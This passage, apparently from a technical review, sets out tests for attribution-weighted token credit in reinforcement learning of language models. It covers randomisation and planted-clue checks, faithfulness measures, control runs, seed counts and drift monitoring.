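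Computing $\kappa$ requires many sampled continuations, so the weights use only the model's uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues measured $\kappa$ on a sample and found it roughly constant across the ranking, except for a peak among the most uncertain 0.25% of tokens. Words such as "Wait" and "But" often appear where several continuations are plausible, so CreditFilter would raise the credit of many of the words whose credit CSCR lowers.

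Part of the gain may not depend on the ranking. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* includes a run that reversed CSCR, raising the credit of sensitive tokens by up to 20% instead of lowering it. This run also improved on GRPO, though by less than CSCR did. Both runs used the same score, so a difference between kinds of sensitivity can't explain why both helped. The GRPO run may have been poor by chance, which would make any alternative look good.

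Uneven weights also have side effects, whichever tokens they favour. With CreditFilter's weights, an update changed the model's output probabilities up to 2.3 times as much as one with equal weights, although the parameters moved no further. The weights therefore acted partly like a larger training step. CreditFilter also trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO in the same number of steps, but it kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of tokens.

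The ranking of tokens matters in some methods. Shuffling DATC's weights removed its whole gain, and inverting the weights lowered accuracy in the experiments on counterfactual importance weighting. There is no comparable evidence for GRAIL, and the reversed run for CSCR suggests that at least some of the improvement would remain with a different choice of tokens.

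## Checks that an attribution-weighted pipeline needs

An engineer can test for most of these faults before training starts, using the tests below in order. Many are established for image saliency maps, but using them on training weights is mostly a proposal, and the full sequence is untested. The running example is a pipeline that weights the tokens of mathematical solutions as GRAIL does. The engineer sets aside 500 rollouts from the starting model and reuses them for every test of the score.

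### Testing the score before training

The randomization test comes first, and it should use the final weights, after any logarithm, standardisation and clipping. The engineer computes the weights once with the real model and once with a copy whose parameters are random, then takes the rank correlation between the two sets within each rollout. The pipeline fails if the correlation stays high, although there is no agreed threshold. If the correlation is middling, it helps to check whether the agreement comes from position or word frequency, since training would reinforce either pattern. The test takes about as much computation as a few training steps.

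Another check, so far only a proposal, is to replace the final answer in each rollout with another plausible one, such as 26 instead of 28, and recompute the weights. Nearly identical weights are a warning, not proof of a fault, because the same steps may bear on both answers.

The input-shift test takes just as little compute where it applies. In a model that adds position vectors to token embeddings, the engineer shifts the two by the same amount in opposite directions, which leaves their sum unchanged. If the weights change by more than rounding error, the method fails the test. The test is established for images but is only a proposal for text.

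Models with rotary position embeddings allow no such exact shift, so the engineer has to change the text, for example by paraphrasing the problem. But a paraphrase can change what the model does, and then the training weights ought to change too. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in tests that add noise to images. In its example, a network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when the noise was up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when it was up to 0.06. The researchers therefore trained a generator to produce images that keep the same class and nearly the same logit, and compared maps only among those images.

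For text, the engineer could keep only the paraphrases that change the log probability of the answer by less than 0.1. The model may compute the same answer differently for a paraphrase, so changed weights prove little by themselves. The test works better when it compares two candidate scores on the same paraphrases.

A proposed check for saturation is to plot the size of the raw scores in each rollout against $1-p$ on logarithmic axes, where $p$ is the probability of the final answer. If the answer is a single token and the gradient saturates as the theory predicts, the points lie near a line with a slope of 1. That alone is no reason to reject the score, because standardising the logarithms removes the common factor. Saturation is a problem if the token ranking turns into noise when the model is confident. To test for this, the engineer computes the scores again in 32-bit precision, which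 takes one more pass per rollout and should leave the order of the tokens almost unchanged. If the order changes only in confident rollouts, the tokens in those rollouts should get equal weights.

Switching to integrated gradients does not make this check unnecessary. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found that the method did well on a convolutional network but little better than random on Swin, an image transformer. They suspect that most of the path from the reference to the input was flat, or that contributions cancelled. Cancellation occurs in the function

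$$f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

On the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the two features are always equal, so the gradient is zero throughout and both features score zero. Yet at $(1,1)$, setting either feature to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

Next, the engineer covers parts of each solution and measures how the probability of the answer changes. Covering single spans is established practice, while covering pairs to find steps that can stand in for each other is a proposal for training weights. The weights fail this check if covering a pair changes the probability a great deal although both spans have low weights. In the problem about Oliver's dishes, covering the subtraction together with the sentence that repeats its result would probably show that the subtraction matters. A solution with ten spans needs 10 runs of the model for the single spans and 45 for the pairs, so 50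 such rollouts would take 2,750 runs.

Covering text produces inputs that the model never receives in use. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* avoids this with a test that replaces one token of a correct solution with the model's second choice, lets the model finish from there and checks whether the answer is now wrong. This is close to the ideal definition of credit, because it compares the chosen token with an alternative. On 500 solutions, both versions of the method ranked more of the decisive tokens near the top than ranking by the model's uncertainty did. The test takes a lot of compute, since a 500-token solution needs 500 new continuations. A single continuation is also weak evidence, because the model may go wrong later for unrelated reasons.

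Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, used a quicker check. Their weights favour tokens where the model is uncertain and has moved away from its starting point. Disturbing the 5% of tokens with the highest weights lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 points for a random 5%. Random tokens are an easy baseline to beat, because many will be word endings or punctuation. Tokens with lower weights but the same uncertainty would be a fairer baseline.

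### Planting a clue whose importance is known

These tests all compare the score with some other estimate of which inputs matter. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) instead trained models that had to rely on a known clue (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*).

They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and otherwise swapped it for the other one. At $r=0.5$ the birds give no information about the labels. They then altered the images in one class, for example with a watermark or a blur. A model that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$, here 50%, so a model that reaches 95% must rely almost entirely on the altered region $F$. The share of the attribution inside that region,

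$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|},$$

should then be close to 1.

Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, but none of the five attribution methods consistently placed nearly all of its attribution in the region that held the clue. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when that region covered 40% of the image. The methods often found a watermark when it was present but missed the same region when the watermark's absence was the clue.

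Attention did worse on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The model classified over 97% of reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of this kind before anyone applies an attribution method to a real model. The following adaptation to token weights is a proposal. The engineer fine-tunes a copy of the model on solutions whose final answer is A or B at random, with one earlier word that reveals the answer. For example, "Thus" could mean A and "Hence" B. Another pair of words, such as "So" and "Now", appears at random and is unrelated to the answer. Once the copy predicts over 95% of the answers in new solutions, it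 must be using the planted word.

The score fails if the planted word does not get one of the highest weights, or if the meaningless word ranks close to it. Moving the planted word around the solution also shows whether its position affects its rank. Each answer needs its own planted word. If "Thus" were the only one, a model could predict B from its absence, and there would be no token to credit.

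The share of attribution is useful only for raw scores. GRAIL's weights lie between 0.5 and 5, so in a solution of 500 tokens one token can have at most $5/(5+499\times0.5)$, or 2%, of the total weight. For final weights, the engineer should look at the token's rank instead. The test takes one short fine-tuning run. Passing it is limited evidence, because the copy has learned a much simpler rule than the mathematics the real model has to do.

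### The limits of faithfulness measures

For ordinary text, where nobody knows the right scores, researchers rely on faithfulness measures. Most of these keep or remove the highest-scoring tokens and record how the output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a flaw in two such measures for language models. One keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and zeros the embeddings of the rest, while the other removes each token with that probability. A method with higher scores overall therefore keeps or removes more of the text.

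On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089), which measures how well the kept words preserve the prediction.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power, chosen so that the average score is the same for every method. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37, while their square roots average 0.53. With the correction, every method beat random scores on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets. The results were much weaker for comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction changes when the high-scoring words are removed. On one of the two main language models, random scores averaged 0.499, gradient times input 0.493 and the plain gradient 0.490.

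The methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the tasks need that much context or whether the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. A wrong order would matter more for training, because the top tokens get the largest updates.

Removing features also creates unusual inputs, and the output may change for that reason alone. A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with this by removing the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset and training a new model on what is left. If the new model does badly, the removed features were informative. Many popular attribution methods do no better than random scores on this test.

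Cai and colleagues blame the ROAR test itself, because a new model can learn from redundant features that the old one ignored. It can also learn from features with strongly negative scores, which ROAR leaves in place. For example, a wheel may have a negative score for "car" because it is stronger evidence for "truck", but a new model can still use it to recognise cars.

Their remedy is to keep the top-scoring features and remove the rest. With 90% of each image removed, integrated gradients beat the plain gradient on all three small datasets, although ROAR had ranked integrated gradients last on handwritten digits. To save time, they also fine-tuned only the model's last layer, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the usual training time, which was about 100 times faster than full retraining.

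Part of the evidence for the new test is that it ranks integrated gradients first, as expected from theory. This is weak support, since a test of attribution methods should be able to contradict the theory. Integrated gradients also has an advantage here, because the test replaces removed pixels with the same reference value that the method uses. For a training pipeline, a separate retraining test is probably not worth running. It measures which features are useful to a newly trained model, and the comparison runs described below measure something similar for the pipeline's own training.

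A faithfulness measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched directly for maps that score well on insertion, a test of how quickly the model recognises the object as pixels are added in order of importance. The resulting maps had the best insertion scores but were noisy and fragmented. On two convolutional networks, Zhang and McMillan then switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction. About 80% of the insertion score remained, so the inserted pixels were producing the prediction largely through other parts of the network. The measure used to evaluate the final scores should therefore not be used in training or to choose settings.

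### Which training runs to compare

Six kinds of training run are worth comparing, using the same data, rewards and settings: runs with the measured weights, equal weights, shuffled weights, weights that depend only on position, inverted weights, and equal weights plus a simple regulariser. Researchers have used most of these controls separately, but running them all together is a proposal rather than established practice. The table shows what each comparison isolates.

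| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Shuffled and equal | The effect of uneven weights, whichever tokens get them |
| Measured and shuffled | The effect of giving the large weights to these particular tokens |
| Position-only and equal | The effect of the positional pattern alone |
| Measured and position-only | What the score adds beyond position |
| Measured and inverted | Whether the ranking points in a useful direction |
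| Measured and regulariser | Whether the score does better than a simpler method |

Shuffling randomly reassigns a rollout's own weights among its tokens, or among its spans if the method weights whole spans. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* instead drew a new random weight between 0 and 1 for every token. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 51.1% with these random weights, 51.3% with equal weights, 53.2% with gradient scores and 53.7% with occlusion scores. The result suggests that noise alone does not help, but the random weights may have been less uneven than the attribution weights.

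Every run should keep the weights that were set by hand. GRAIL gives answer tokens a weight of 5.0, and if the run with equal weights lacked this rule, the rule's effect would look like an effect of the attribution score.

For the position-only run, the engineer averages the measured weights over each tenth of the reasoning, separately for correct and wrong rollouts, and gives every token the average for its tenth. A U-shaped pattern might have weights of 1.2 in the first and last tenths and 0.95 in between, which average 1. If this run does as well as the run with measured weights, the attribution score has added nothing beyond position.

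Zhang and colleagues ran such a control on Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 36% with equal weights, 36% with random weights of matching variance, 37% with weights based on position or length, and 43% with their full method. Position therefore explained little of their gain, though they don't report how much the control results varied between runs. Position could explain more of GRAIL's gain, because GRAIL's weights have a known positional pattern.

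The simplest inversion replaces each weight $w$ with $2-w$, which keeps an average of 1. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) used this inversion to test weights based on the model's confidence. On logic puzzles, the original weights beat equal weights, while the inverted weights performed about the same as equal weights. The formula fails for weights above 2, since a weight of 5 would become −3 and reverse the update. In that case, the engineer can reverse the ranking instead, giving the largest weight to the lowest-scoring token.

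The regulariser should have the same side effect as the weights. If weighted training keeps the model's outputs more varied, the control should use equal weights and a bonus for variety, tuned until its outputs are just as varied. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* shows why variety is worth recording. When its reversed method raised the weights of sensitive tokens by up to 50% or 100%, the model's entropy (how varied its choices are) rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.8 respectively, with little improvement in accuracy.

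The weights should also average 1 in every rollout. Lafuente-Mercado similarly fixes their total, to separate the redistribution of credit from a change in the size of the update. Updates can still differ in size when the average is the same, so the engineer should record how far each one moves the output probabilities.

Every method being compared needs the same amount of tuning. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, the AlpacaEval win rate was 41.5%, 49.6% and 46.0% with upper limits on the weights of 2, 4 and 8, respectively. Trying several settings for only one method also gives it more chances to score well by luck. On average, the best of three equally good settings will score about 0.85 standard deviations above their true mean.

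### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.6 points, and that the expected gain $\delta$ is 0.9 points. These are roughly the figures that Khandoga and colleagues reported for Qwen3-1.7B. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, each kind of run needs

$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=2\,(2.8)^2\left(\frac{0.6}{0.9}\right)^2\approx 7$$

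random seeds. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, and an ordinary t-test, which estimates it from the runs, needs about eight seeds. With three seeds, the number Khandoga and colleagues used, the chance of detecting such a gain is only about 30%.

The spread of 0.6 may be an underestimate. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents try to improve language models, reports standard deviations over three training seeds that are mostly between 1 and 3 points. With a spread of 2 points, detecting a gain of 0.9 would take 78 seeds per kind of run. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), however, reports a spread of only 0.3 points over three runs. Estimates from three runs are very uncertain. If the results follow a normal distribution, a measured spread of 0.6 is compatible with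 a true value anywhere from 0.3 to 3.8. Repeating the equal-weights run several times before designing the full comparison is therefore worthwhile.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recommends repeating the same training recipe with different seeds as a separate control. In its experiments, results varied across seeds about twice as much as the usual error bars suggested. *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single seed for measurements such as speed, where repeated batches within one run show the variation, but not for a two-point gain from reinforcement learning.

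Six kinds of run with seven seeds each make 42 training runs. Comparing the measured weights with five controls makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. Testing each comparison at the 1% level corrects for this but requires 11 seeds, or 66 runs. A plan with fewer runs is to start with measured, equal and shuffled weights, which takes 21 runs at the 5% level, and to add the other three controls only if the measured weights beat both equal and shuffled weights.

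Small tests also add noise. Pala and colleagues report that GRAIL raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 27.78% to 36.67%. With three solutions to each of the 30 problems, that is a rise from 25 to 33 correct answers out of 90. If all the answers were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least eight correct answers about one time in five. But answers to the same problem are not independent, so repeating the test on the same problems would produce less variation than this, and using 30 different problems could produce more.

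*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between evaluations that differed only in their random seed, with especially large ones on AIME 2024. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* used 32 solutions per problem and reported standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. Sampling more solutions takes much less compute than training more models, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

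### Testing for drift during training

Scores can pass every test at the start of training and then get worse as the model changes. The engineer should therefore repeat the tests at regular checkpoints on the same 500 rollouts. Because the text is fixed, any change in the scores comes from the model.

The proposed check for amplification also requires computing the scores in the run with equal weights, without using them in training. Suppose the scores give an opening phrase an average weight of 1.3 at the start. If that rises to 1.6 in the run that trains with the scores but stays at 1.3 in the equal-weight run, training with the scores has amplified the artifact. If it reaches 1.6 in both, ordinary training is the cause. Counting filler words in new rollouts shows whether the model's writing is drifting as well. Computing the scores at each checkpoint takes one forward and one backward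 pass per rollout, a small part of the total compute.

The pipeline needs to check its final scores with a method it did not use in training, which for GRAIL could be covering spans or substituting tokens. Such checks are established practice in image and text classification. If other methods show no change, training has probably changed the score without changing what the model relies on.

The report should also include accuracy on the training problems. If it falls while test accuracy rises, as in the visual question answering experiments, the method may only be weakening the model's reliance on a shortcut it had already learned. Testing on shifted data then shows whether a gain remains when such shortcuts no longer help. For mathematics, the shifted data could include newly written problems, other subjects and unfamiliar answer formats.

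Zhang and colleagues chose their settings on AIME 2024 alone and tested on other benchmarks as well. Their method led the strongest competitor by 4 points on AIME 2024 and by 3 on AIME 2025, but by only 1.0 to 1.7 points on four other sets of mathematics problems and on tests of science and programming. The lead may be smaller there because the settings were chosen on AIME 2024, or because the tests differ. Either way, the smaller lead is a better guide to what a user would gain on new problems.

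The table pairs each fault with its test.

| Fault | Test | Sign of failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights depend on the text and not on the model | Recompute the final weights with random parameters | Weights stay nearly the same | One pass per rollout |
| Weights depend on an arbitrary encoding | Shift token and position vectors in opposite directions | Weights change | One pass per rollout |
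| Saturation | Plot scores against confidence and recompute them in higher precision | Token order changes in confident rollouts | One pass per rollout |
| Repeated or interchangeable steps score low | Cover single spans and pairs | A pair matters but both spans have low weights | 55 runs of the model for ten spans |
| The score misses what the model uses | Plant a word that determines the answer | The word does not rank near the top | One short fine-tuning run |
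| Weights follow position | Train with position-only weights | Results match the measured weights | One set of training runs |
| The gain comes from uneven weights alone | Train with shuffled weights | Results match the measured weights | One set of training runs |
| The ranking is uninformative or backwards | Train with inverted weights | Results match or beat the measured weights | One set of training runs |
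| The gain comes from a side effect | Train with a simple regulariser and record training accuracy | The regulariser does as well | One set of training runs |
| Training amplifies an artifact | Track scores on fixed rollouts, with and without weighting | The artifact grows only with weighting | One pass per rollout at each checkpoint |
| Only the score used in training improves | Judge with a different attribution method | The improvement does not transfer | Depends on the method |
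| The gain works only on familiar problems | Test on shifted data | The gain disappears | Extra evaluation |
| The gain is due to chance | Repeat each kind of run with about seven seeds or more | The difference is within the noise | Multiplies the cost of training |
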